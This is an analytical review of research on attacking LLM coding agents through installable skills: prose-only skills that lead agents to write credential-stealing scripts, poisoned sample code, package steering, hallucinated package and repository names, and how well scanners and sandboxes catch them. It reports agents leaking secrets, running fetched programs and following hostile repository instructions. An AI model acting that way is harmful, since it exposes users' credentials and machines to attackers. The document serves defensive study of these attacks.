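A skill can get a malicious program onto a computer without containing one, because the agent can write it. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that describe the harmful behaviour only in prose, presented as a compliance rule or routine maintenance. A user with such a skill installed might ask for an analysis of recent changes to a project. The agent reads the skill, turns the description into a script and runs it with the user's access.

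The researchers first compared three versions of a skill that steals data. One contained the source code, and another had written instructions with the harmful commands spelled out. The third only described the same behaviour, presenting it as telemetry (reports that software sends about its own operation). Security scanners stopped the first two and classed the third as benign. Claude Code, running the model MiniMax-M2.7, then wrote the missing script and leaked credentials from the test machine. This single test case shows that the attack can work without any code in the skill, but it doesn't show which version an agent is most likely to obey.

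A larger test used 12 skills, each with 50 harmless programming tasks, on three agents (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and three models. Six were designed to steal environment variables, settings that often include access keys. The other six were designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The table averages the results over the three agents.

| Model | Sent all the targeted secrets | Sent only harmless or incomplete data | Ran the fetched program |
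|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.11% | 19.89% | 30.56% |
| GLM-5 | 52.45% | 24.33% | 25.88% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.00% | 48.56% | 64.44% |

Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that capable, carefully trained models are more vulnerable, because GPT-5.4 mini leaked all the secrets most often. But the first two columns total 77% to 85% for every model, so all three sent something to the attacker about equally often. They differed mainly in whether they identified which data the vague text referred to. In one partial leak, the model sent the machine's name and operating system instead of its secrets. GPT-5.4 mini was also less than half as likely as MiniMax-M2.7 to run the fetched program. Capability seems to explain the leaks better than training to follow rules does, though three models are too few to settle it.

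Vague wording can therefore work against the attacker, because wording that hides the purpose from a reviewer can also hide it from the model. If the model does detect the purpose, it may refuse. In one run, it recognised that the skill was telling it to download and execute unknown code, and stopped.

"Payload-less" describes only half of these attacks well, namely the data-theft skills, in which the agent wrote the whole program during the session. The other skills fetched a program made of ordinary code from an outside server. The data-theft skills are better evidence of a new kind of attack than the altered PowerPoint skill, because a reviewer has no script to compare with the text. They still required an agent that could read secrets and reach the network, and the tests assumed that the user had already installed the skill.

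### Poisoned examples

Documentation often includes sample code, which agents adapt just as human readers do. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker adding a few harmful lines to such a sample, without putting any instruction to steal data in the skill. One example shows how to extract text from a PDF but also sends the computer's environment variables to an outside address. When a user asks for help with a PDF, the agent bases its own script on the sample, including the extra lines, and runs it.

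The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and had a model expand them to 1,070. They tested each skill on eight combinations of agent and model, using a request that matched the skill's description. They counted the runs in which the agent wrote the harmful code or settings separately from those in which it also executed them.

| Agent | Model | Wrote it only | Executed it | Run failed with an error |
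|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

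The paper's headline range of 11.6% to 33.5% counts harmful code that the agent only wrote as well as code it executed. This overstates immediate harm, although a developer might later run the written code. Errors, however, cause the figures to understate harm. MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands completed only 380 of its 1,070 runs, and it executed the harmful code in 72% of the completed runs.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, executing 25 of the 1,070 samples. It executed none when the researchers replaced the examples with plain written orders to do harm. Eighteen of the 25 changed settings or package sources, which developers often do. Only one sample, a nine-line script, succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. It added another registry to the settings of pip, Python's package installer. Many companies run a private registry, so the change looks normal. The script steals nothing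 when it runs, but whoever controls the added registry may be able to supply packages that the developer installs weeks later.

### Steering the choice of packages

An attacker who already has a malicious package in a public registry only needs to get agents to recommend it. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this dependency steering in *Trust Me, Import This*. In their main test, a developer asks for code that fetches something from the web. Most Python programmers would use the requests library, but the altered skill steers the model to awesome_request.

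They measure success for a skill S over a set of prompts Q:

THR(S) = (1/|Q|) Σ Pr[P ∈ Deps(M(S, q))]

Here M(S, q) is the model's answer to prompt q with the skill loaded, Deps lists the packages that the answer imports, installs or declares, and P is the attacker's package. THR is the average chance, over every prompt in Q, that an answer includes the attacker's package.

On one set of prompts, a plain recommendation in the skill produced rates of 7.14% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.50% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After a program rewrote the skill over several rounds, the rates rose to 78.57% and 100%. On questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, the rewritten skills had less effect. For the most popular questions of all time, the rates ranged from 21.43% to 62.07% across five models.

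The high rates come from a setting that rewarded a skill only for getting the package into the answer and didn't penalise it for looking suspicious. When the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or heavily obscured it, the rate fell to zero. The skill therefore has to name the package in a recognisable form, which a reviewer can look up. The study also used small open models, much less capable than those in commercial coding agents, and counted recommendations, not installations.

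THR stands for "targeted hallucination rate", but the name is misleading because a model that recommends a package because its instructions favour it hasn't invented anything. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) examines an attack closer to real hallucination. The attack changes a skill so that the agent invents more package names in general, and an attacker could then register those names.

### How react-codeshift spread

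An invented name can also spread without an attacker. The best-documented case is in Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, published by the security vendor Aikido.

On 17 October 2025, a single change added 47 model-written skills to the public GitHub repository wshobson/agents. Eriksen found no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two contained commands to run a tool named react-codeshift through npx, a program that runs npm packages and offers to download any that are missing. Nobody had ever published a package with that name. Eriksen thinks the model merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The commands included plausible file paths, so a reader had little reason to doubt them.

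Other people then copied the repository. About 100 of the copies are forks (GitHub's term for linked copies of a whole repository) and keep the file in the same place. One user put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone translated it into Japanese, and another person replaced npx with a rival program but kept the package name.

Eriksen started looking for unpublished package names in July 2025. When he extended the search to GitHub in December, react-codeshift appeared in over 200 repositories. The number had reached 237 by 14 January 2026, when he registered the name with an empty package. If an attacker had registered it first, the same commands would have downloaded malware.

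The package had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen says an unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and then none. He attributes the 12 later downloads to agents that were following the skills. That is plausible, but 12 downloads are very little evidence, and the count doesn't show whether an agent ran the command or a developer typed it.

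The error was also less widespread than the figure of 237 suggests. Every copy traces back to the same change in wshobson/agents, mostly through forks, and Eriksen found none in major repositories. He describes the pattern as agents teaching agents, but people seem to have done most of the copying he documents.

### How often models invent package names

Package hallucination occurs when a model names a software package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers such names in advance. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

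The standard early measurement is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the overall rate was 19.7%.

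In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The first versions of his paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November he checked every name against the live registries, and the rates fell by about a fifth. Most of the drop came from correct code that had been miscounted, because a Python package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code.

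| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst by one measure and best by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, does not stand out from the others, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models may have closed among the strongest ones. These models have hardly improved on the best commercial models of 2024.

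These models answered without tools. An agent that looked up a package before installing it might do better. A model also doesn't always accept a false package name from a user. In a test described in *Names Can Hurt* (2026), prompts asked for ten made-up packages. The model tried to install only one under the requested name and substituted real packages for six.

Attackers also seem slow to use invented names. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. It is unclear how many of the others did, because Churilov did not inspect most of them, and researchers and registries also reserve names. His list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public for those six months. Only one of the 104 names now on that list was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names,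 but the study was large enough to detect only a large effect. Old malware may be as much of a concern, since the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malicious packages.

### Invented repositories and skill names

Models get names wrong far more often when they have to name something newer than their training data. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers can exploit this, under the name HalluSquatting. A GitHub address contains an owner and a project, but people often remember only the project. When a user asks an agent to download a project without naming its owner, the model may guess the owner. An attacker can find out in advance which wrong owner models tend to name, register that account, and put hostile instructions there.

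The researchers asked six models for the download command for 15 projects, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten projects from 2025, but in only 0.9% for five well-known projects from 2018 or earlier. The paper's abstract gives "up to 85%" for downloads of repositories, which does not match its detailed results. An attacker could use only some of these errors. For the recent projects, 27% of answers named an owner whose account name anyone could register, and many of the others named an account that already belonged to someone.

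Letting the agent search the web prevented most of the wrong addresses. In 1,381 test runs with the coding agent Cursor CLI, the address was right 93.4% of the time when the agent searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it did not. The agent skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request.

To test the whole attack, the researchers registered the owner name that models most often invented for librepods, a popular project, and put test instructions in a repository under that name. Six coding assistants downloaded the repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the product and the type of attack. All the trials used this one project, which the researchers chose as a case study.

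The same thing happened with skills. When the researchers asked the OpenClaw assistant to install 14 skills by their displayed names, it chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials. It often dropped a word or turned the displayed name into an identifier that the registry didn't use. The researchers had picked these 14 skills because their names were easy to get wrong, so the rate for skills in general is probably lower.

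### Output that returns as input

In the react-codeshift case, a model wrote the name by mistake, someone saved it in a repository as part of a skill, and agents could then read it as an instruction. Nothing in the file marked the name as a guess. If one of those agents had repeated it in a new skill or project file, others could have read it there. Agent memory could also spread a mistake, even without a repository, because some products save notes in one session and load them into the context of the next.

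Whether an error or an attack grows in this way depends on how many new copies each copy produces. If agents load a file n times, and each time have a probability w of writing its harmful part into another file that agents will read, the average number of new copies is:

R = n × w

The number of copies tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when R is below 1. For example, if agents load each copy 50 times and repeat the harmful part 4% of the time, R is 2. If they repeat it 1% of the time, R is 0.5. Both rates are invented, and none of the experiments in this section measured w.

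Evidence supports some parts of this loop. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, Codex ran without asking for approval and wrote three altered settings files for package installers, which remained after the session ended. Such a file can affect every later installation. This is persistence rather than a loop through the model, because the installer, not a model, reads the file.

The worms Hades and Miasma also spread through agent settings, but ordinary code did the copying. A worm can therefore use agents to start itself without needing them to repeat its text.

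Spira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a prompt copied itself from one AI email application to another. This comes closest to spread through models alone. Email suits this because one assistant's output arrives directly as another's input, whereas a skill or project file has to be saved and published before a stranger's agent can load it. The real skills that rewrite an agent's goals also contain instructions to spread this way, but there is no report that any agent complied.

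A worm that spreads from one skill to another through the models' own writing is still conjecture. So is the botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) in the title of Spira and colleagues' paper. Their experiments show that several products will download the same hostile repository and follow its instructions, which could give an attacker control of many machines, but the researchers did not build such a network. Their attack also doesn't need one victim's machine to infect the next.

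### Developers copy bad code too

The objection is right that none of these mistakes is unique to models, and many of them happened before agents. Developers paste commands from forums, follow outdated tutorials and install packages they have not checked. Eriksen thinks most people would approve the npx download as readily as an agent does, and people seem to have done most of the copying in his case.

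Agents give people less time to notice a mistake. In the librepods tests, a single request sometimes led Gemini CLI and Cline to download the repository, read its README and carry out the hostile instructions. A developer doing the same work by hand would see the command before running it, though many would run it anyway.

Even a small error rate also adds up over many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included an invented package in 2.75% of its answers. If each answer carried the same independent risk, a developer who asked 50 similar questions would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one invented name (1 − 0.9725⁵⁰). Most invented names would only cause a failed installation, because nobody has registered them.

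Different users also get the same errors. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. In Spira and colleagues' tests, one address accounted for at least 90% of a model's answers in 12 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project. Typosquatting works because typing errors are also predictable, but an attacker can't test thousands of developers in advance to see what they mistype. An attacker can test models in advance, and Churilov estimates that a survey like his would cost about $1,160.

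Software can also check package names as fast as agents produce them, and a web search prevented most of the wrong downloads in Cursor CLI. Checking only that a package exists is weaker. That check would have caught react-codeshift before 14 January 2026, but the name existed from that date, so the check would have passed regardless of who had registered it.

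## Can scanning before installation find these attacks?

A registry can scan a skill on upload, and a user can scan it before installing it. Existing file and package scanners should find most malicious skills if these are ordinary malware. But if the harm can come from how text and code work together, those scanners should miss many malicious skills, and a scanner that reads both should do better.

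Recall is the share of malicious items that a scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both are needed to judge a scanner, because one that flagged everything would have perfect recall but wouldn't separate malicious items from harmless ones.

### A test on 7,944 skills

Guo and colleagues ran twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills were the 703 real ones from ClawHub, 3,214 generated ones that had passed the tests in closed containers, and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. Some scanners only apply fixed rules, such as a search for suspicious commands. Others also have a language model judge the skill's text and scripts.

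Sentry Skill Scanner, which combines rules with a model, had the best recall. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23.4%. With its rules alone, it caught 28.7% of the malicious skills. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of them and flagged only four harmless skills.

Combined attacks were not especially hard to find. The three best scanners, all of which use a model, each caught at least 98.9% of them. Cisco's scanner, using rules alone, caught 72.0% of the combined attacks but only 46.9% of the attacks through code. Guo and colleagues explain that a combined attack often leaves an explicit trail, in which the text gives an instruction to fetch a file and a script then runs it. Splitting an attack between text and code therefore doesn't automatically hide it, although nobody had adjusted these skills to get past a scanner.

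Attacks that used only instructions were harder to detect. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the instruction attacks, and only 35.8% of those that put biased or false material into the agent's answers. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to answer, so a scanner has to judge whether such an instruction serves the advertised task. In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks and more than 91% of every kind of harmful behaviour in the test. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on instruction attacks.

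### Why the ranking changes with the sample

VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9% when the test includes only the 703 real malicious skills. The table separates these from the other 3,241 malicious skills, almost all of which were generated. The figures for the second group are derived from the published totals.

| Scanner | Recall on 703 real skills | Recall on the other 3,241 | Recall on all 3,944 | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
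|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (rules and model) | At least 92% | About 99% | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco (rules and model) | 98.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.0% | 89.4% | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 77.2% | 18.1% | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 7.2% | 21.6% | 4 |

Most of the real skills used a fake prerequisite to deliver a conventional malicious program, which antivirus engines recognise. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials and 3 of the 18 that stole data. The generated skills cover all 108 combinations in the taxonomy about equally, so malware delivery makes up a small part of them. A scanner's overall recall therefore depends on the mix of attacks the testers chose.

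The 703 may also make VirusTotal look better than it is, because it had helped to expose some of them. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that VirusTotal had found more than 300 infected skills from a single ClawHub account. Catching known malware again doesn't show how well a scanner would detect the next campaign.

Guo and colleagues conclude that testing scanners only on real attacks would mislead a reviewer about which scanner is better. That is right for someone preparing for attacks that are still rare. A registry trying to block malicious skills uploaded this month has more reason to care about the real attacks, even if two accounts published most of them. The choice of sample affects the top of the ranking less, since Sentry's and Cisco's model-based scanners beat VirusTotal on both groups. Their disadvantage is the number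 of harmless skills they flag.

VirusTotal's current service may also do better than the version in this test. Guo and colleagues describe testing a multi-engine scan, whereas The Decoder reports that ClawHub's checks include Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model to analyse what a skill does. VirusTotal has also begun to study hostile instructions directly. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills.

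### Tools made for packages or prompts

Guo and colleagues also tried five scanners for software packages and six detectors for prompt injection or unsafe text. None worked well enough to use alone. OSSGadget, Microsoft's package scanner, caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. GuardDog, from Datadog, flagged just 49 harmless skills but caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones.

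The prompt-injection detectors had the same problem. Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the test. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged six harmless skills and caught 12.9% of the malicious ones. Another Meta detector, Prompt Guard 2, flagged a larger share of the harmless skills (31.4%) than of the malicious ones (26.2%).

A package scanner is made for code and a prompt-injection detector for text, so pairing them could cover both. If an alarm from either tool counts, the pair raises all the false alarms of both, and one pair flagged every skill, harmless or not. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with almost no false alarms caught 5% of the malicious skills or fewer, and the pairs that caught most attacks also flagged at least 80% of the harmless skills.

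Combining verdicts discards the evidence behind them. If a code scanner and a text detector both cleared the altered PowerPoint skill, their verdicts would not show that the text passes a private file to the upload script. Guo and colleagues argue that to detect this, a scanning tool has to follow the file from the text into the script.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers gave the prompt-injection detectors the text and scripts as a single input, and they note that such tools tend to overreact to long text full of code. GuardDog also did badly on code. Its totals imply that it missed at least 1,305 of the 1,914 generated skills whose attacks used malicious code, alone or in combination. Its rules were written for packages and may not fit the places where skills put code. That part of the failure is consistent with the view that these attacks are ordinary malware in a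 new format and need new rules.

### How many alarms are true

A false-positive rate of 23.4% is a bigger problem in a registry, where nearly all skills are harmless, than in a test where half are malicious. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub in April 2026, a base rate of 0.95%. This is a lower bound, because they closely examined only the skills that their own scanner had flagged.

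If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is true is:

P(malicious | alarm) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At Sentry's rates, a scan of the whole registry would flag about 617 of the 627 malicious skills and about 15,350 of the 65,530 others. About 4% of those 15,967 alarms would be correct. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each alarm (an invented figure), checking them all would take more than 2,600 hours.

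At its current rates, VirusTotal would catch about 135 of the 627 malicious skills and miss the other 492. It would also raise about 66 false alarms, so about 67% of its alarms would be true. If the malicious skills resembled the 703 real ones, its recall would be 87.9% and it would catch about 551. ClawHub's malicious skills probably do resemble those 703 for now.

Other surveys found smaller shares of malicious skills, and the smaller the share, the more likely an alarm is to be false. According to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), ESET classed about 1% of 60,000 skills as malicious in March but 0.3% of almost 900,000 by May, although the number of malicious skills had grown fivefold. Liu and colleagues' earlier survey of two other registries confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious.

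| Survey | Base rate | True alarms at Sentry's rates | True alarms at VirusTotal's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub | 0.95% | 3.9% | 67% |
| ESET | 0.33% | 1.4% | 42% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | 0.7% | 26% |

Passing a scan also lowers the chance that a skill is malicious. At Sentry's rates and Zhao and colleagues' base rate, about one in 5,000 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with about one in 106 before the scan. At VirusTotal's rates on the full test set, the risk would fall only to about one in 134. A sensitive scanner may therefore be worthwhile, despite its false alarms, for a user who can choose among many similar skills, because a harmless skill rejected by mistake is easy to replace. It would suit a registry less well, because blocking a quarter of harmless uploads would drive away the people who write skills.

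These calculations depend heavily on the 4,000 harmless skills, which were the most downloaded on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues chose them because false alarms about popular skills affect the most users. Popular skills may also install more software, run more commands and use more access keys than the average upload, which would make them look more suspicious to a scanner. The researchers relied on ClawHub's screening and the skills' popularity to judge them harmless, and did not check each one for malice.

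That choice probably also made VirusTotal look more accurate. According to The Decoder, ClawHub scans every skill with VirusTotal and blocks any that it classes as malicious. Harmless skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged might therefore have been missing from the registry when the researchers collected their sample. The figure of four false alarms in 4,000 is probably too low, and doubling it would reduce the share of alarms that were correct from 67% to about 51%.

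### False alarms about ordinary tools

*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes false alarms at a small company that ran another scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on the skills it used, with rules only and no model. The scanner advised against installing 15 of the 53, almost all of them official plugins from the vendors of the company's tools, and passed the six that the company had written itself. The flagged skills included ones for writing commands, writing hooks and creating other skills, which a rule about commands and hooks would be expected to flag. One company's collection can't establish an error rate.

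A scanner could avoid some such mistakes by looking outside the skill's folder. According to Kim and colleagues, *Malicious or Not* (Holzbauer and colleagues, 2026) showed that information about the surrounding repository can substantially change whether a skill is classed as malicious. Zhao and colleagues describe the same work as a way to reduce false positives. For example, a skill that uploads files to an unfamiliar address might look alarming on its own but make sense in the repository of the company that owns the address. However, an attacker could also publish a convincing repository to make a malicious skill look legitimate.

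### Translating instructions into operations

Zhao and colleagues built the Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS), published in October 2026. It tries to trace attacks across text and code without running the skill or relying entirely on a model's judgement.

SCS first divides SKILL.md into steps at its headings, lists and code blocks. A language model then translates each step into Python-like code. The model may use only a short list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script, installing a package or sending data over the network. A step that only explains how to format an answer produces no code.

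Ordinary software then checks the translation. It rejects any operation that isn't on the list and any reference to a result that doesn't exist yet, and sends the errors back to the model to correct. SCS also restores missing connections between steps. If one step reads config.json and the next processes "config.json", the model may have copied the file's name where it should have referred to the contents. SCS replaces the name with the result of the first step so it can follow the data.

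The scanner builds a graph from these lines, connecting each operation to the operations that use its result. It builds a similar graph from the skill's scripts, where it can recognise 191 Python functions, 91 JavaScript functions and 59 shell commands. Then it joins the two graphs so that it can follow a file from the text into a script.

Each value v in the graph gets three labels:

σ(v) = ⟨T, S, C⟩

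T describes how far SCS trusts the value's source, from 0 for fully trusted to 3 for untrusted. S describes how sensitive the value is, from 0 for public to 4 for highly sensitive, which would suit a password. C is the set of capabilities involved in producing it, such as reading a file or using the network. When an operation combines two values, the result normally gets the worse trust label, the higher sensitivity and all the capabilities of both:

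⟨T₁, S₁, C₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, S₂, C₂⟩ = ⟨max(T₁, T₂), max(S₁, S₂), C₁ ∪ C₂⟩

For example, suppose a script combines a stored password, labelled ⟨0, 4, {READ}⟩, with text from an unknown website, labelled ⟨3, 0, {NETWORK}⟩. The result is labelled ⟨3, 4, {READ, NETWORK}⟩. SCS passes the labels along the graph until they stop changing, then applies fixed rules. One rule reports possible theft if a value with sensitivity of at least 3 reaches an operation that sends data out. Another reports a risk if content hidden in an obscure encoding reaches an operation that executes it.

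The model still has to translate the text and distinguish real instructions to override an agent's rules from other mentions of doing so, such as a quotation in a security guide. Zhao and colleagues checked the translation on 400 steps from real skills, using five models. The models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly in every respect that the researchers had annotated.

### What SCS found

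In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, averaged over the five models. On average, 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious, which means it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 117 harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that SCS had the best average accuracy and recall of the eight methods they compared. Its lead over AI-Infra-Guard comes mostly from AI-Infra-Guard's poor results with one model, GPT-OSS-120B. With the other four models, the two scanners averaged almost the same F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are true. SCS's clearer advantages are that its results varied less from model to model and that it used about a quarter as many tokens as AI-Infra-Guard.

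SCS also found the altered PowerPoint skill with every model. Two scanners with fixed rules missed it, and three that use models either missed it or gave different answers depending on the model. AI-Infra-Guard and SkillSpector caught it but also reported some wrong or irrelevant evidence. SCS's success here is less impressive because Zhao and colleagues used this example to explain why such a scanner was necessary.

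The ClawHub scan shows the effect of the base rate in practice. SCS flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills. Zhao and colleagues ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. About 25% of the flags were correct, compared with 80.2% in the balanced test.

The scan also suggests that popular skills cause more false alarms than ordinary ones. SCS wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless skills in the test set, many of which were among ClawHub's most installed. Across the registry, it flagged 1,846 skills that reviewers did not confirm as malicious, or 2.8% of all skills not confirmed as malicious. Zhao and colleagues do not report which model they used for the registry scan, but even the model with the fewest false alarms had wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless test skills. If the false alarm rate of Sentry's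 scanner were also lower on ordinary skills, by a similar factor, about 15% to 25% of its alarms on ClawHub would be true instead of 4%. A reviewer would still see several false alarms for each real attack.

Much of what SCS found was already known. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 confirmed skills, and VirusTotal had already exposed the larger one. A registry could have removed those 552 by banning two accounts. The other 75 skills are a better measure of what the scanner added, but there is no count of how many were already known. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 could still be found in ClawHub's public records, and the registry had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious.

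### Attacks revised to avoid detection

Attackers can test malicious skills against a public scanner before uploading them. Help Net Security reports that researchers have got malicious skills past a wide range of existing scanners.

Kim and colleagues had three models alter 17 skills that Anthropic publishes, then revise the results using feedback from three scanners. This produced 187 altered skills, grouped by the model that wrote the attacks. The harm in these skills depends on how the written instructions lead an agent to use the code.

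| Scanner | Detection rate across the three groups |
|---|---|
| SkillScan | 0.0% to 1.3% |
| skill-security-scan | 2.1% to 7.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 9.2% to 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% to 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.4% to 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8% to 89.6% |

Snyk's scanner caught at most one in six of these skills, compared with 77.2% of the real ClawHub skills in Guo and colleagues' test. The low figures for skill-security-scan and Snyk Agent Scan are unsurprising, because both supplied feedback. But SkillScan did worst even though it supplied none.

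The test's 13 categories also go beyond malware to include hidden advertising, false citations and deliberately poor code, which a security scanner might reasonably ignore. The test measures whether a scanner flags a skill before anyone loads it, not whether an agent would obey the skill, so some of the attacks that scanners missed might not have worked.

The results still support part of the argument that hybrid artifacts need different defences, because rules that look for suspicious strings miss attacks where the suspicious part is how an instruction relates to a script. But a strong general-purpose model that reads the whole skill finds most of these attacks.

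### A small scanner for one machine

Using a frontier model to check every skill costs money and sends the skill's contents to another company, which a business may not allow. Kim and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to do the same job on a local machine. They had GPT-5.4 write analyses of 1,219 altered skills, then trained the small model to imitate them.

Each analysis has four steps. It states the skill's purpose and the operations that purpose requires, then lists anything in the folder that goes further. It then relates these extras to nine security principles, such as whether the user is told about a change, and names the kind of attack. For example, a skill that edits spreadsheets needs to open them, but if it also changes what runs when the office program next starts, that change needs an explanation.

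Training raised the small model's detection rate on the 76 altered skills written by GPT-5.4 from 17.1% to 88.2%. GPT-5.4 itself detected 86.8%, one skill fewer. Training on the first step alone gave a rate of 1.3%. Adding the list of extra operations raised it to 25.0%, and adding the security principles raised it to 57.9%. The remaining gains came from naming the attack, correcting mistakes in the training examples, and making the model begin its answer at the last step.

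The training and test skills came from different sources, so the small model had not memorised the test skills. But GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks in both sets and the analyses that the small model learned from. The small model may partly have learned to recognise how GPT-5.4 writes attacks, and the 88.2% result could be lower for attacks from another source.

Kim and colleagues also tried the model on 200 real skills from ClawHub. It flagged 8 of the 100 that the marketplace had labelled clean and 73 of the 100 labelled suspicious. The suspicious skills were mostly borderline cases, because ClawHub hides the worst from its public catalogue. With a false-positive rate of 8% and the 88.2% detection rate, about one alarm in ten would be correct at the ClawHub base rate. The 8% figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 100 clean skills. Scanning costs about 0.4 cents per skill, compared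 with 2.8 cents for GPT-5.4.

### Running a skill to see what it does

A scanner that only reads a skill has to predict what an agent would do with it. The alternative is to let an agent use the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and record what happens.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, a tool of this kind from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It watches the requests programs make to the operating system, because a skill that steals credentials has to read them and send them somewhere, however innocent its text and code look. The tool marks sensitive data when the agent or a script reads it, then follows the mark through files, programs, network connections and the agent's own context. If a skill produces new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate gives them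 to the agent in the same session so a multi-stage attack can continue.

In a synthetic test, SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. It caught 87% of real malicious skills. If malicious skills were as common as they are on ClawHub, an 87% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate would mean that about 29% of its alarms were correct, compared with 4% for Sentry's scanner. This comparison is rough because the two tools were tested on different harmless skills.

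Running a skill in a sandbox should also help detect the "payload-less" skills that Liu, Hu and colleagues tested, because the sandbox could record the agent's own script reading the secrets and sending them out.

A sandbox can detect only what happens during the test run. It can miss an attack if the agent ignores the harmful sentence that time, or if the attack triggers only on a particular date or request. In Guo and colleagues' tests, attacks that used only instructions left no signs in the system's records, so a skill that makes an agent give biased advice could pass. Each check also takes far longer than reading the files, because an agent has to carry out a task.

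A registry could save time by using a sensitive scanner first and then running only the flagged skills in a sandbox. At the rates above, Sentry's scanner would send about 15,967 skills to the sandbox, which would then flag about 537 malicious ones and 307 harmless ones. About 64% of the skills flagged by the sandbox would be malicious, and the registry would miss 90 of the 627 malicious skills. These figures assume that the two tools make unrelated mistakes, which is probably false because a harmless skill that uploads private files for a good reason could trigger both.

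## Do signing, pinning and curation still work?

Scanners try to recognise a harmful package from its contents. Package registries also rely on the older remedies of signing, pinning and curation. A signature shows who published a package, a pin fixes its contents, and a curated list records that a reviewer accepted it. None of these shows that the package is harmless, but each can stop some attacks that a scanner would miss.

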